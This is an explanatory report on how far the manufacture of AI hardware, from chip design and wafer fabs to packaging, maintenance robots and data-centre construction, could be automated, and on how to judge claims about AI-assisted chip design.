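# Automating the manufacture of AI hardware: how to assess it and how to plan for it

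## What AI hardware is made from, who makes it, and what automating it means

AI hardware is the physical equipment used to train and run AI systems: specialised processors, the memory beside them, the servers and networks that connect them, and the data centres and power supply they depend on. Companies in Asia, Europe and North America make it in a long chain of steps. Machines already do most of the work in some steps, while people do nearly all of it in others. Forecasters and planners need to know how much of the remaining human work AI and robots could take over, and how fast the output of AI hardware would grow if they did.

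Anyone who forecasts AI progress is also assuming something, often tacitly, about how many chips the world can make, because AI development requires computing power. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economic study of the supply chain, treats AI as the product of a stack of inputs. Developers use computing power, data and algorithms to train a model, then need more computing power to run it for users. Computing power comes from chips, which in turn need electricity and refined minerals. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, describes computing capacity for AI as growing exponentially and the chip supply chain as increasingly strained. AI could also speed up chipmaking. The extreme case is what the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, a set of AI systems and machines that could maintain and expand themselves with no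 human work.

### From design to finished chip

The supply chain begins with chip design. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of neural networks many operations at a time. Most companies that design these chips do not make them. Nvidia leads the market, and AMD is its best-known rival. Google designs its own chips with help from Broadcom, and Amazon's are designed by its subsidiary Annapurna Labs with support from firms such as Marvell and Alchip, according to Epoch AI. Engineers at all these companies use electronic design automation software, which simulates how a chip will perform before it goes into production. Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain* lists Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens among the suppliers of this software.

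The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon, 12 inches across in advanced fabs, and the fab builds many copies of the same chip side by side on it, in layers. One machine deposits a film of material. Another coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch away whatever the pattern leaves uncovered, then clean and measure the result, and the cycle repeats. An advanced chip needs hundreds to thousands of such steps. The finest patterns require a lithography machine that uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

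Cycle time is the time a wafer takes from entering the fab to leaving it finished. An advanced wafer takes months, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to see the full effect on finished chips.

A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. An AI accelerator is large, so a wafer holds only dozens of them, and some will not work. The share that work is called the yield. A lower yield raises the cost of each working chip and reduces the fab's output. For example, Epoch AI estimates that a wafer of the 3-nanometre generation (the name of a manufacturing technology, with lower numbers for newer ones) sells for about $20,000. Suppose it holds 60 dies. At a yield of 80%, 48 of them work, and the wafer costs about $417 per working chip. At 40%, it costs about $833 per working chip, and the fab makes half as many working chips with the same machines in the same time.

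TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, is the dominant maker of advanced processors. It is a foundry, meaning it makes chips that other companies design. In the second quarter of 2026 it took 72.5% of contract chipmakers' worldwide revenue, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung of South Korea was next with 5.9%, followed by China's SMIC with 5.4%. AI is only part of TSMC's business. According to its annual report for 2025, it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, including chips for phones, cars and games consoles.

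An accelerator can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows that gap. It is a stack of several dies of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. Three memory makers, SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, supply essentially all HBM from their own fabs. SK hynix sells the most and depends on it more than the other two, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). Samsung leads in DRAM as a whole. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives it 38% of revenue, SK hynix 29%, Micron 21% and the Chinese newcomer CXMT 9%.

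Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory stacks into one working component. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries data between them. Packaging was once a fairly simple last step, but *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that it now determines how fast data moves, how much power the component draws, how well it sheds heat and how many of the expensive dies end up in a usable product. A packaging failure can ruin a good processor and the memory attached to it. TSMC does most of this work for AI chips, while MacroPolo lists ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States and JCET of China as the leading firms in packaging and testing generally.

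After a wafer is finished in the fab, Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting it, then about eight more weeks for packaging, final assembly and tests.

AI's share of these markets varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. A planner could in principle move fab capacity from phones to AI, but there is little HBM or CoWoS capacity left to move.

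### Tools and materials

Fabs buy their machines from specialist toolmakers such as ASML and Applied Materials, a US company whose equipment deposits and removes the thin films that make up a chip. Other companies grow and slice the silicon, or supply gases, light-sensitive chemicals and metals. Many of these markets have few sellers, as the market shares below show. Most of the shares are market-tracker estimates for 2025, and some change from quarter to quarter.

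| Product | Supplier | Share of world supply | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | Top three firms | 74% | Akimitsu |
| AI accelerators | Largest firm | 86% | Akimitsu |
| Fab equipment of all kinds | Top five firms | 70% | Akimitsu |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Akimitsu |
| Silicon wafers, before processing | Top five firms | 90% | Akimitsu |
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC | About 90% | Epoch AI |
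| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms | About 57% | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC | About 90% | Akimitsu |
| Primary gallium | China | 99% | Akimitsu |

Prices are a poor guide to which inputs matter. Akimitsu notes that a small percentage change in an input's price changes a product's cost by that percentage times the input's share of the cost. Suppose gallium, a metal that refiners recover as a by-product of processing aluminium ore, made up a thousandth of a chip's cost (a figure chosen only for the arithmetic). A 10% rise in its price would then raise the chip's cost by 0.01%, but a manufacturer that cannot get the gallium it needs cannot make the chip. The same is true of a cheap spare part or a rare skill, so an assessment of automation has to count physical quantities and hours of work as well as money.

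### From chip to working data centre

Assembly firms mount the finished chips on circuit boards, build the boards into servers, and install the servers in racks with their own networking, power and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers do much of this work. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) names Foxconn and Wistron as the company's assembly partners in Texas, where production has begun and is still growing. The many smaller components are harder to trace than the chips. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) places their production in Asia, the United States and countries close to the data centres, such as Mexico. It also calls chips the most expensive item in an AI data centre.

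The racks go into a data centre, a large industrial building full of electrical and cooling equipment. Nvidia works on its reference designs with suppliers including Vertiv, Schneider Electric, Eaton and Trane Technologies. Construction is split among many contractors and their crews, and no single company dominates it as ASML dominates EUV machines. The trades Nvidia lists are electricians, pipefitters, welders, ironworkers, heating and cooling technicians, and networking and computer specialists.

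The last step in the supply chain is electric power, which data centres get from utilities and other generating companies through the public grid, or from their own generators on site. The difficulty is getting a grid connection, so market shares are of little use in assessing this step. Akimitsu reports that a typical new generator in the United States waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid, up from under two years in 2008. New transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Much of that time is administrative delay, which robots on the building site would not shorten.

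### Four kinds of work

"Automation" can refer to at least four kinds of work along this chain, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

Running the process is the routine work of carrying wafers between machines, choosing which batch goes next and starting the programmed step. Engineering decisions include setting the temperatures, timings and chemical mixtures beforehand, and afterwards working out why a batch failed and what to change. Equipment maintenance covers repairs and preventive maintenance, which is the scheduled cleaning, part replacement and recalibration of machines. Building the factory and its tools includes pouring foundations, installing pipes and assembling the lithography machines.

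Each kind of work acts on a different part of output. For a single fab,

working chips per month = finished wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield.

A fab that finishes 10,000 wafers a month, with 60 dies on each and a yield of 70%, makes 420,000 working chips a month. Routine operation and maintenance mostly affect the number of wafers, because idle machines process none. Engineering mostly affects the yield, though better settings can also speed up a step. Construction and toolmaking determine the number of fabs. If the machines already run around the clock, a robot that replaces the last person carrying wafers by hand may save a wage but add almost no chips.

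TSMC's advanced fabs are automated in the ordinary sense of the word, and they show how far automation of the first kind can go while people remain essential to the rest of the work. Automated handling systems, which include mobile robots, move wafers within fabs and between several of TSMC's very large ones. Software helps decide which wafers go to which machine.

An automated fab still has engineers. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC describes a move from the "automated fab" to the "intelligent fab", in which machine learning helps with dispatching, equipment tuning, process control, diagnosis and quality inspection, leaving engineers more time to solve problems. The company spent 6.5% of its revenue on research and development in 2025, according to its report for that year. Some of this work is done in individual fabs, where it mainly aims to improve the manufacturing process. In 2025,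 the lithography researchers worked on, among other things, reducing overlay errors, which are misalignments between one layer of a chip and the next, and dealing with defects in materials.

Technicians keep the machines working. A program can detect from sensor readings that a vacuum pump is about to fail, but in today's fabs a person generally still has to shut the machine down, replace the pump and check that the machine is clean enough to restart. When companies report using AI in "maintenance", they often mean only the detection. Nvidia says the construction boom that needs skilled trades for data centres also includes fabs, packaging plants, power stations and transmission lines.

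So readers can conclude very little from the word "automated" in a company's announcement without knowing which of these jobs it covers. The term "autonomous fab" is also ambiguous. It usually means a fab where software makes the operating decisions and machines do most of the physical work, but companies define it differently. The chip industry association SEMI presents the AI-driven autonomous factory as a future goal, with a roadmap of five technology stages from wafer processing to packaging.

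### The order of an assessment

It makes most sense to start an assessment by listing the work that people still do in the fab, and then to test how much AI adds to chip design and process engineering. Data-centre construction and server assembly need to be assessed separately because they involve different physical work. The assessment can then identify the steps that limit how fast output can grow, since automating any other step may change little. It is worth calculating how fast output would grow if machines helped to build more machines, or choosing and dating milestones, only once those limits are known. The dates can then be used to check companies' automation plans, governments' industrial plans and the hardware assumptions in existing scenarios. After this work, a planner can write a scenario exercise that includes hardware automation and judge which conclusions the evidence supports.

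## Listing the work that people still do in a chip fab

It is better to list tasks than job titles. A "process technician" may load wafers in one fab and rebuild vacuum pumps in another, and some of the people who repair the machines work for outside firms and aren't on the fab's payroll. An assessor can find most of the tasks by following a wafer carrier through the fab to see where production stops until a person acts, and then watching a single machine for a month or so to see what people do to keep it usable. For each task, the assessor should note how often it comes up, how many hours of work it takes, who employs the workers, whether the machine stands idle in the meantime and what a mistake would cost.

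### What the machines already do

In a modern fab for 300 mm (12-inch) wafers, the carrier is a sealed plastic box called a FOUP (front-opening unified pod) that holds up to 25 wafers. A vehicle hanging from a ceiling rail picks up the box, carries it across the fab and lowers it onto a shelf at the front of the next machine. The machine reads the box's tag, opens the box and takes out the wafers with a small robot arm. In normal operation, nobody touches the wafers or the box.

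Dispatching software decides where the box goes. It records the steps each batch has been through and ranks the batches waiting for each free machine, using arrival order and other factors. Some wafers have to reach the next step within a few hours of cleaning, before the bare surface reacts with air, and a machine may be cleared for only some steps. If two batches are waiting for the same furnace and one has 40 minutes left before it needs cleaning again, that one will usually go first.

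Other software loads the recipe, which is the list of settings for the step, such as gas flows, pressure, temperature and duration. Operators used to pick the recipe by hand, and a wrong choice could ruin a whole batch. During the step, sensors record conditions inside the machine, and fault-detection software compares their readings with those from good runs. If the pressure rises too slowly, for example, the software can stop the machine or put the batch on hold.

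The last of these systems is run-to-run control, which uses measurements from one batch to correct the settings for the next. Suppose a machine should deposit a film 100 nanometres thick and normally adds 2 nanometres a second, so the recipe lasts 50 seconds. The latest batch comes out at 98 nanometres, which implies a rate of 1.96 nanometres a second. A single measurement may be off, so a typical controller moves its estimate only part of the way towards the new rate. If it moves halfway, to 1.98, the recipe for the next batch will last 50.5 seconds.

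A controller can compensate for a machine getting dirtier by lengthening a step slightly each day, but it can't remove the dirt. Once flakes start to fall from the machine's inner walls onto the wafers, someone has to open the machine and clean it.

### What is left to people

Preventive maintenance is the most regular of the remaining jobs. Repairs involve many of the same movements, but they come without warning and begin with a diagnosis. Replacing a failed pump fixes the problem if the pump failed from age, but not if it failed because a valve elsewhere let in something it shouldn't have.

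Robots have started to help find faults. At a GlobalFoundries fab in Singapore, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot checks equipment for unusual heat and reports possible problems with recommended solutions (Subhani, 2026, *Singapore key to US chipmaker GlobalFoundries’ quest to equip humanoid robots*). This work belongs under inspection rather than repair in an assessor's list.

Installing a new machine takes a larger crew. Workers move it into place, connect it to power, gas, cooling water and vacuum lines, and align its parts. Engineers then qualify it by running test wafers, and later real products, until the results match those of machines already in use. This can take weeks or months. A fab needs little of this work once it reaches full size, so its staffing figures from then on will understate the labour needed for growth.

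Engineers also investigate defects. They look for what the bad wafers have in common, examine some under an electron microscope and test possible causes on new wafers. AI can help find patterns, but a person still has to decide which experiments are worth the machine time.

People also handle exceptions, which are easy to leave off the list because they aren't scheduled. A carrier gets stuck on its rail, or a tag becomes unreadable. Two measurements of the same batch disagree, and the software puts the batch on hold. A wafer breaks inside a machine, and a technician has to find every fragment before production can restart. Each may be rare, but a large fab has so many machines that staff have to be ready for them at any hour.

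A "lights-out" factory can run with nobody inside. Wafer transport in a leading fab comes close to this, but people often mistakenly describe the whole fab this way. Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*, for instance, describes humans as "barely present at all" in the cleanest production areas in Arizona, Korea, Texas and Taiwan. That may be fair for the aisles where carriers move, but technicians are more likely to be inside or behind a machine that is out of service, or on the floor below with the vacuum pumps and gas-treatment equipment. Many of the engineers work at desks elsewhere on the site.

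### Headcounts and what they can show

Chipmakers rarely publish staff numbers by task, but they announce total jobs and planned capacity for new sites, and buyers of old fabs sometimes give similar figures. The table compares TSMC's original plan for one advanced fab in Arizona, its later plan for two less advanced fabs in Kumamoto, Japan, and an old fab in Newport, Wales, at the time the chipmaker Nexperia bought it. The Newport fab uses 200 mm wafers, so the last column converts its output to 300 mm wafers, which have 2.25 times the area.

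| Site and date of figures | Chips | Staff | Wafers a month | Staff per 1,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab, 2020 plan | 5-nanometre processors | 1,600 | 20,000 | 80 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, two fabs, 2024 plan | 6- to 40-nanometre chips | 3,400 | 100,000 | 34 |
| Newport, 2021 | Older types, including power chips | About 450 | 35,000 (200 mm) | About 29 |

Staff per wafer is close to useless as a measure of automation. The oldest fab has the fewest staff per wafer, even though its designers in the early 1980s expected workers to carry the wafers. Advanced fabs probably need more people because each wafer goes through many more steps, on more machines, and each machine needs maintenance and engineering. TSMC's two sites also differ by more than a factor of two, even though the company planned both with modern wafer transport.

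The numbers are rough. TSMC's are round figures for planned jobs and capacity, and the company has since enlarged its Arizona project several times. Capacity also differs from the number of wafers a fab finishes. The job totals include office staff but generally leave out employees of toolmakers and contractors who work on the site. This omission matters a lot. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants* reports that contractors share the maintenance work with on-site engineers at Samsung, so a robot could replace many hours of labour without changing the company's own headcount.

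These figures are good enough to show that a fab employs hundreds or thousands of people, but not how many of them a maintenance robot could replace. To estimate that, an assessor needs the hours worked on each task, taken from maintenance records and contractors' invoices. A fab would probably share those documents only under a confidentiality agreement.

### One machine, task by task

Plasma etchers are an example of why maintenance has been hard to automate. A plasma etcher uses an electrically charged gas to remove material from a wafer inside a sealed chamber. The gas also wears away parts of the chamber and leaves residue on its walls. The table describes a typical cleaning, though details vary between models.

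| Task | Who does it now | What a machine would need |
|---|---|---|
| Decide when to clean | Software counts wafers or hours of use, and an engineer can change the date | Reliable signs of wear, so that it cleans neither too early nor too late |
| Make the chamber safe | The etcher flushes out gas and lets in air; a technician locks off power and gas supplies | Switches and valves it can operate, with sensors to confirm that each is off |
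| Open the chamber and take out worn parts | Technicians, with a hoist for heavy parts | The exact position of each bolt, and a grip that won't chip brittle rings |
| Clean the walls | A technician in protective clothing; in some fabs, a robot | Access to corners, resistance to chemicals and a way to detect remaining residue |
| Replace the seals | A technician | The ability to tell similar seals apart and to feel whether one lies flat in its groove |
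| Fit new parts and tighten bolts | A technician; in some fabs, a robot | Precise alignment and control of force |
| Close the chamber and check for leaks | A technician starts the test and the etcher runs it | A way to find the source if the test fails |
| Run test wafers and return to production | Software runs the tests; an engineer handles doubtful results | Rules for borderline results, and someone accountable for the decision |
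| Deal with a stuck bolt or broken part | An experienced technician, sometimes with the toolmaker's engineer | Diagnosis of an unfamiliar fault and freedom to depart from the procedure |

Software already does much of the first task and the last round of testing. The tasks in between are manual and differ from one machine to another. Even if a robot can clean one etcher, the next model may have bolts in different places or require parts to be removed in a different order. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, a fab has to standardise these procedures before robots can do them, and Samsung's new fab-robot team is still defining routes, work areas and parts storage.

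Small mistakes can also be very expensive. Two seals may look almost identical but be made of different kinds of rubber, one of which breaks down in the plasma. If a technician or robot fits the wrong one, the chamber may pass its leak test and then start shedding particles days later. If the chamber processes 20 wafers an hour and nobody notices for 12 hours, 240 wafers are exposed. At Epoch AI's estimate of $20,000 for a finished 3-nanometre wafer, that puts up to $4.8 million of product at risk. The actual loss would usually be smaller, since some wafers would survive and others would be at an early stage, but it could still be many times the price of the robot.

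A long procedure makes this worse. If a cleaning involves 40 separate actions and a robot gets each one right 99.5% of the time, it will complete only about 82% of cleanings without an error (0.995 multiplied by itself 40 times). At 99.99% per action, the figure is 99.6%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody catches them. A camera or a torque sensor could catch many, so the quality of the checks may matter as much as the accuracy of the robot arm. People also make mistakes, so the robot's error rate should be compared with theirs on the same job.

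Fabs also have some advantages for automation. They are clean, well lit and carefully mapped, and the same machine model may appear dozens of times in one building. An industry source told Korea JoongAng Daily that fixed routes and equipment make fabs easier to automate quickly than the unstructured places where general-purpose humanoids have to work. This seems right for routine cleaning, but it is much less convincing for the last row of the table, where the work is difficult because something has not gone to plan.

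### What Dextro does

The best-documented attempt to automate this kind of work is Dextro, a mobile robot arm from Lam Research, a US maker of etching and deposition machines. Lam calls it a cobot, or collaborative robot, meaning that it works alongside people. According to *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024), it cleans etch chambers and replaces worn parts while a human operator controls it. This covers only parts of the cleaning and fitting tasks in the table above, so a fab that uses Dextro still needs people to maintain it.

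Lam has been extending the robot to more tool types. In July 2025 its chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors on a call that the company had added three in a single quarter (MarketBeat, 2025). By the first quarter of 2026 Dextro covered eight tool types, up from six a quarter earlier, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). A count of tool types gives little idea of how much work the robot does, because Lam could have one Dextro or several hundred in use for a given type. The potential market is large, with more than 100,000 Lam chambers in use, according to a summary in MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*.

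The evidence for Dextro's benefits is weaker. In 2025 Archer claimed that it made machines of the same type perform more alike, kept them available more of the time, lowered operating costs and in some cases raised yield. In 2026 he said customers had seen higher output and, in some cases, better yield. He gave no figures for these gains in either account. The claims are plausible, since a robot can tighten a bolt to the same force every time, but Lam sells the robot and chose which customer results to mention.

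A useful test would compare similar chambers in the same fab over several months, some maintained by hand and some with Dextro. It would report how long each chamber was out of production, how often it passed its first test after cleaning and how many hours people worked on it. The hours worked need separate attention because a robot with a human operator could make cleaning much faster while saving little labour.

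Even so, shorter cleanings could be valuable. If a robot cut the time a chamber is out of production for planned maintenance from 10% to 5%, the chamber would be available 95% of the time instead of 90%. The fab could then make about 5.6% more wafers if that chamber had been limiting its output, but no more if the delay was elsewhere. MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%* reports that Lam's finance chief, Doug Bettinger, has put the industry's use of its capacity at about 100%, so at least some fabs should have a use for the extra hours.

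### Humanoids in old fabs, and new fabs for robots

STMicroelectronics, a European maker of chips for cars and industrial equipment, plans instead to use humanoid robots. In March 2026 its head of manufacturing, Thomas Morgenstern, showed an industry conference a video of a robot placing a wafer carrier into a machine. According to the Reuters reporter Nathan Vifflin, Morgenstern said the robot was the company's first humanoid and that he expected more than a hundred in its plants within the next couple of years. Amadore's *StMicroelectronics brings humanoids to chip factories* gives the end of 2027 as the reported date and says that plants outside Italy will come first.

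The supplier, the Italian start-up Oversonic Robotics (2025), announced that the first robot was at work in STMicroelectronics' packaging and test plant in Malta. That plant handles chips after they leave the wafer fab, so success there would be weaker evidence about maintenance inside a wafer fab than the headlines about "chip factories" might suggest.

Loading carriers is also a job that leading fabs automated long ago, with rails and hoists. Fabio Gualandris, who oversees manufacturing at STMicroelectronics, told Amadore that the robots would also use dangerous chemicals to clean machine parts that are still hot. Workers have to wear heavy protective clothing for this and dislike it. A humanoid that could do it reliably would take over the cleaning part of maintenance, but not the rest.

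Morgenstern told Vifflin that one humanoid could replace three out of four shifts. If that is right, a hundred robots could do the work of about 300 shift workers. For comparison, the company's 2024 restructuring plan proposed the departure of 5,000 employees. Morgenstern's estimate assumes that the robot works about as fast as a person and rarely breaks down, but neither Vifflin nor Amadore reports measurements of its speed or reliability. STMicroelectronics also has a commercial reason to be enthusiastic, since it wants to sell sensors, motor drivers and other components to makers of humanoids.

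Still, a humanoid makes sense for an old building, because the aisles, doors and machines suit the human body and the company can add robots one at a time. Amadore puts the price at about €140,000 for a prototype built from scratch and below €70,000–80,000 with regular production. At €75,000 each, a hundred robots would cost €7.5 million before installation and support. Upgrading the machines or rebuilding the fab would be much harder. Vifflin notes that old fabs often can't take newer machines, and that demolishing and rebuilding them involves high costs, regulatory hurdles and negotiations with unions.

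In a new fab, designers can change the job to suit a robot that has no legs or humanlike hands. They can leave room for a wheeled arm behind each machine, mark the floor and equipment so that the arm can find its position, and store spare parts in trays it can reach. Toolmakers can also use the same bolts throughout a product line, or group the parts that wear out in a single module that a robot swaps for a clean one. A technician could then refurbish the used module at a bench while the machine keeps running.

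Automating this work depends more on the machines than on the building. A chipmaker can build a fab with plenty of room for robots and still fill it with etchers whose seals only a person can reach. Lam and its competitors would have to redesign their equipment so that robots could service it, and chipmakers would have to qualify the new versions before using them on valuable wafers. The chambers already in use will need cleaning for years, so an assessor should estimate the remaining human work separately for existing and new machines.

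## Testing what AI adds to chip design and process engineering

Engineers do much of the work behind a chip at a desk, so AI can help with it without robots. They design the circuits, choose the settings for each manufacturing step, calculate the patterns to print and work out why wafers fail. Companies claim large gains from AI in all four jobs. Before using such a claim in a forecast, an assessor should find out what the company compared the result with, who ran the comparison and whether the work went into a product. Some claims immediately fail these checks. Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times* describes a start-up that illustrates its system with an evaluation at an unnamed chip company, so outsiders cannot check the baseline.

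### Searching for machine settings

To develop a new etching step, a process engineer starts with a target, such as a deep, narrow hole with nearly vertical walls, and looks for a recipe, or combination of settings, that produces it. The settings interact. More power, for example, may deepen the hole faster but also wear away the mask that protects the rest of the surface. Eleven settings with ten possible values each would give 100 billion recipes. A trial on a real wafer costs more than $1,000, so engineers typically test about a hundred recipes.

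Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues (2023), in *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development*, measured how much of that cost algorithms could save. All of them worked at Lam Research, which makes the Dextro robot. In their game, players submitted recipes to a simulated plasma etcher and got back six measurements and a picture of the resulting hole. Each recipe cost $1,000, plus $1,000 for each batch. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting the target.

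Three senior and three junior engineers played. They ordered four recipes at a time on average and nearly always changed only one or two settings. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the juniors for the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the recipes tried so far and uses it to predict the result of every untried recipe, with an uncertainty for each. The program tries a recipe that looks promising or whose predicted result is very uncertain, adds the new result to the data and repeats. Kanarik and colleagues ran three such algorithms, none of them trained in etching, 100 times each. Only 13 of the 300 runs cost less than the best engineer's attempt. The team stopped most of the others at $105,000 but let one continue, and it reached the target after spending $739,000.

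The researchers then tried "human first, computer last". They gave the algorithm the best engineer's early experiments and a narrower range of settings to search, and it chose the remaining experiments. With the best algorithm and the best moment for the handover, the median cost fell to $52,000, including the engineer's share. Handing over earlier left the algorithm with too little data, while handing over later meant paying for experiments by the engineer that no longer helped much. People found the right region quickly but struggled to get all six measurements right at once, while the algorithms could adjust many settings together.

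The baseline was demanding because it was the best of six engineers rather than the average. But the rules favoured people, since the algorithms ordered one recipe at a time for $2,000 each, while an engineer's batch of four cost $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also started with no knowledge of plasma physics. Current language models have been trained on text about it, so the finding that a person must go first may hold less well today than the finding that algorithms are good at the final adjustments. The game counted only money, but on real machines an algorithm that orders one recipe per round would also have to wait for a test wafer each time.

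Lam's later statements are weaker evidence than the experiment. Lam said in a press release, reprinted as *AI for IC process technology development* (2023), that it was building the lessons into its own development work. Lam Research slides then described the result as a 50% cut in "chip development costs", and Electronics360's *Human-machine hybrid chip process cuts cost by 50%, Lam study* (2023) made a similar claim in its headline. But the team halved only the cost of finding one recipe for one simulated step, in a process that has hundreds of steps. A before-and-after cost for a real process would be much more useful to a forecaster.

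### AlphaChip and the choice of baseline

Chip design starts with an architecture, which sets out the chip's main units and how data moves between them. Engineers describe the circuits in a hardware language such as Verilog and check their behaviour in simulation. Software then turns the description into logic gates, places them and routes the wires between them. Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it for manufacture, a step called tape-out. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge design at well over $400 million and the time at 18 to 36 months.

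Google's AlphaChip helps with one part of chip layout, the placement of macros, which are large blocks such as memory arrays. It learns from a score for each finished placement. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Google researchers claimed that it took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human designers on every key measure. Google DeepMind said in 2024 that Google had used AlphaChip for three generations of its TPU chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*.

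Critics objected to the baselines used to judge AlphaChip, including simulated annealing, an old method that makes random changes to a layout and gradually stops accepting changes for the worse. In a 2022 study at Google, researchers claimed that a properly built version of annealing beat AlphaChip. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) also found that annealing did better than AlphaChip. AlphaChip's developers replied that the critics had not trained the system on other chips first, had given it too little computing power and had tested it on older chip technologies.

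The critics repeated the work with Google's released pre-trained model, twice the suggested number of training rounds and newer test designs. On a design from Google, AlphaChip took 55 hours with eight graphics processors and scored 0.761, while annealing took 11 hours on ordinary processors and scored 0.750 (lower is better). AlphaChip scored slightly better on one large design, but Cheng and colleagues concluded that annealing and human designers remained ahead.

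They also found that the score, a quick estimate based on wire length, density and congestion, was a poor guide to the quality of the finished chip. For one processor, a human layout scored worse than AlphaChip's (1.105 against 0.825, where lower is better) but needed 29% less wire and about 5% less power once software had completed the design.

Google has used AlphaChip in designing production TPUs, but this does not show that it did better than the method Google would otherwise have used. The published comparisons give little reason to assume a large gain, and *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) still treats expert-level placement as an unsolved problem.

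### AI that writes circuits

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, changes code rather than layouts. A person supplies a starting program and an automatic test. Language models propose changes, and the system keeps the best correct versions to build on in the next round, as *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains. Google DeepMind tried it on the Verilog for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits to remove, TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked, and Google put the change into an upcoming chip. However, Google DeepMind also reported that its ordinary design software found the same saving at a later stage, so the chip would probably have been no larger without AlphaEvolve.

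OpenAI has better evidence from Jalapeño, a chip it designed with Broadcom to run AI models for users. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced logic cell area by about 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI says tests of the manufactured chip validated these changes. Tom's Hardware reports a reduction of 8%, not 13%, for what appears to be the same vector unit, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

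Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. OpenAI credits AI, Broadcom's expertise and close work between its own hardware and software engineers. Chip analysts at SemiAnalysis accept that AI sped up the design, but they also credit heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very strong team. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so we can't tell how much of the time saved was due to AI. The area savings are easier to interpret because engineers can compare two versions of the same circuit, although OpenAI made this comparison itself.

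OpenAI also reports improvements of up to 14% in AMD's main graphics processor, on a combination of power, performance and area. It says AMD has included some of the changes in a design already sent for manufacture. Both claims are OpenAI's account of its own product. If the second is accurate, it is a good sign, because AMD has its own experts and a lot to lose from a faulty chip.

Projects that leave more of the work to AI have generally got less far towards a product. The table covers VerCore, by the start-up Verkor; two designs by the start-up Architect Labs; and a student competition. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* reports on one of the Architect Labs designs, and *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes the competition. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, so they can run a design on it without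 making a new chip.

| Design | What people did | What AI did | Reported result | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore, a small processor core | Wrote a 219-word specification | Circuit code, tests and layout, in 12 hours | 1.48 GHz, against a goal of 1.6; similar to a low-end Intel processor of 2011 | Layout, tested only in simulation |
| Redwood, an AI accelerator | Two architects wrote the specification | Circuit code, checking and firmware, in under two weeks | 3.4 times the performance per watt of a small Nvidia computer, if made as projected | Running on an FPGA |
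| Frostbite, a general-purpose processor | Chose the programs it had to run well | Architecture, circuit code and checking | 4.59 times the performance per watt of a core the company won't name | Layout, tested only in simulation |
| Eleven student competition designs | Students directed the work; mentors and engineers finalised nine designs | Wrote and revised circuit code | All passed the physical checks | Sent for manufacture |

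VerCore is an impressive demonstration, but Kundu notes in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had made the chip. Its layout also relies on an academic imitation of a 7-nanometre process, so Verkor would have to redo it for a real fab. Krishna and colleagues, who built the system, openly report its mistakes. It once worked as if fewer lines of code would shorten a signal's path through the chip. When the specification didn't limit clock cycles per instruction, it sometimes produced a much slower processor. They think experienced architects will still have to guide such systems. They also predict that teams will be able to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, but a small core is weak evidence for that.

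Frostbite's measured advantage depended heavily on the test programs. It was 6.02 times on the ten programs that Architect Labs used to tune the design, but 3.83 times on the fifteen it held out, which is the fairer figure. The clock speed also fell from 800 MHz in an early estimate to 500 MHz in the final layout. Performance claims made before the layout stage therefore need a large downward adjustment.

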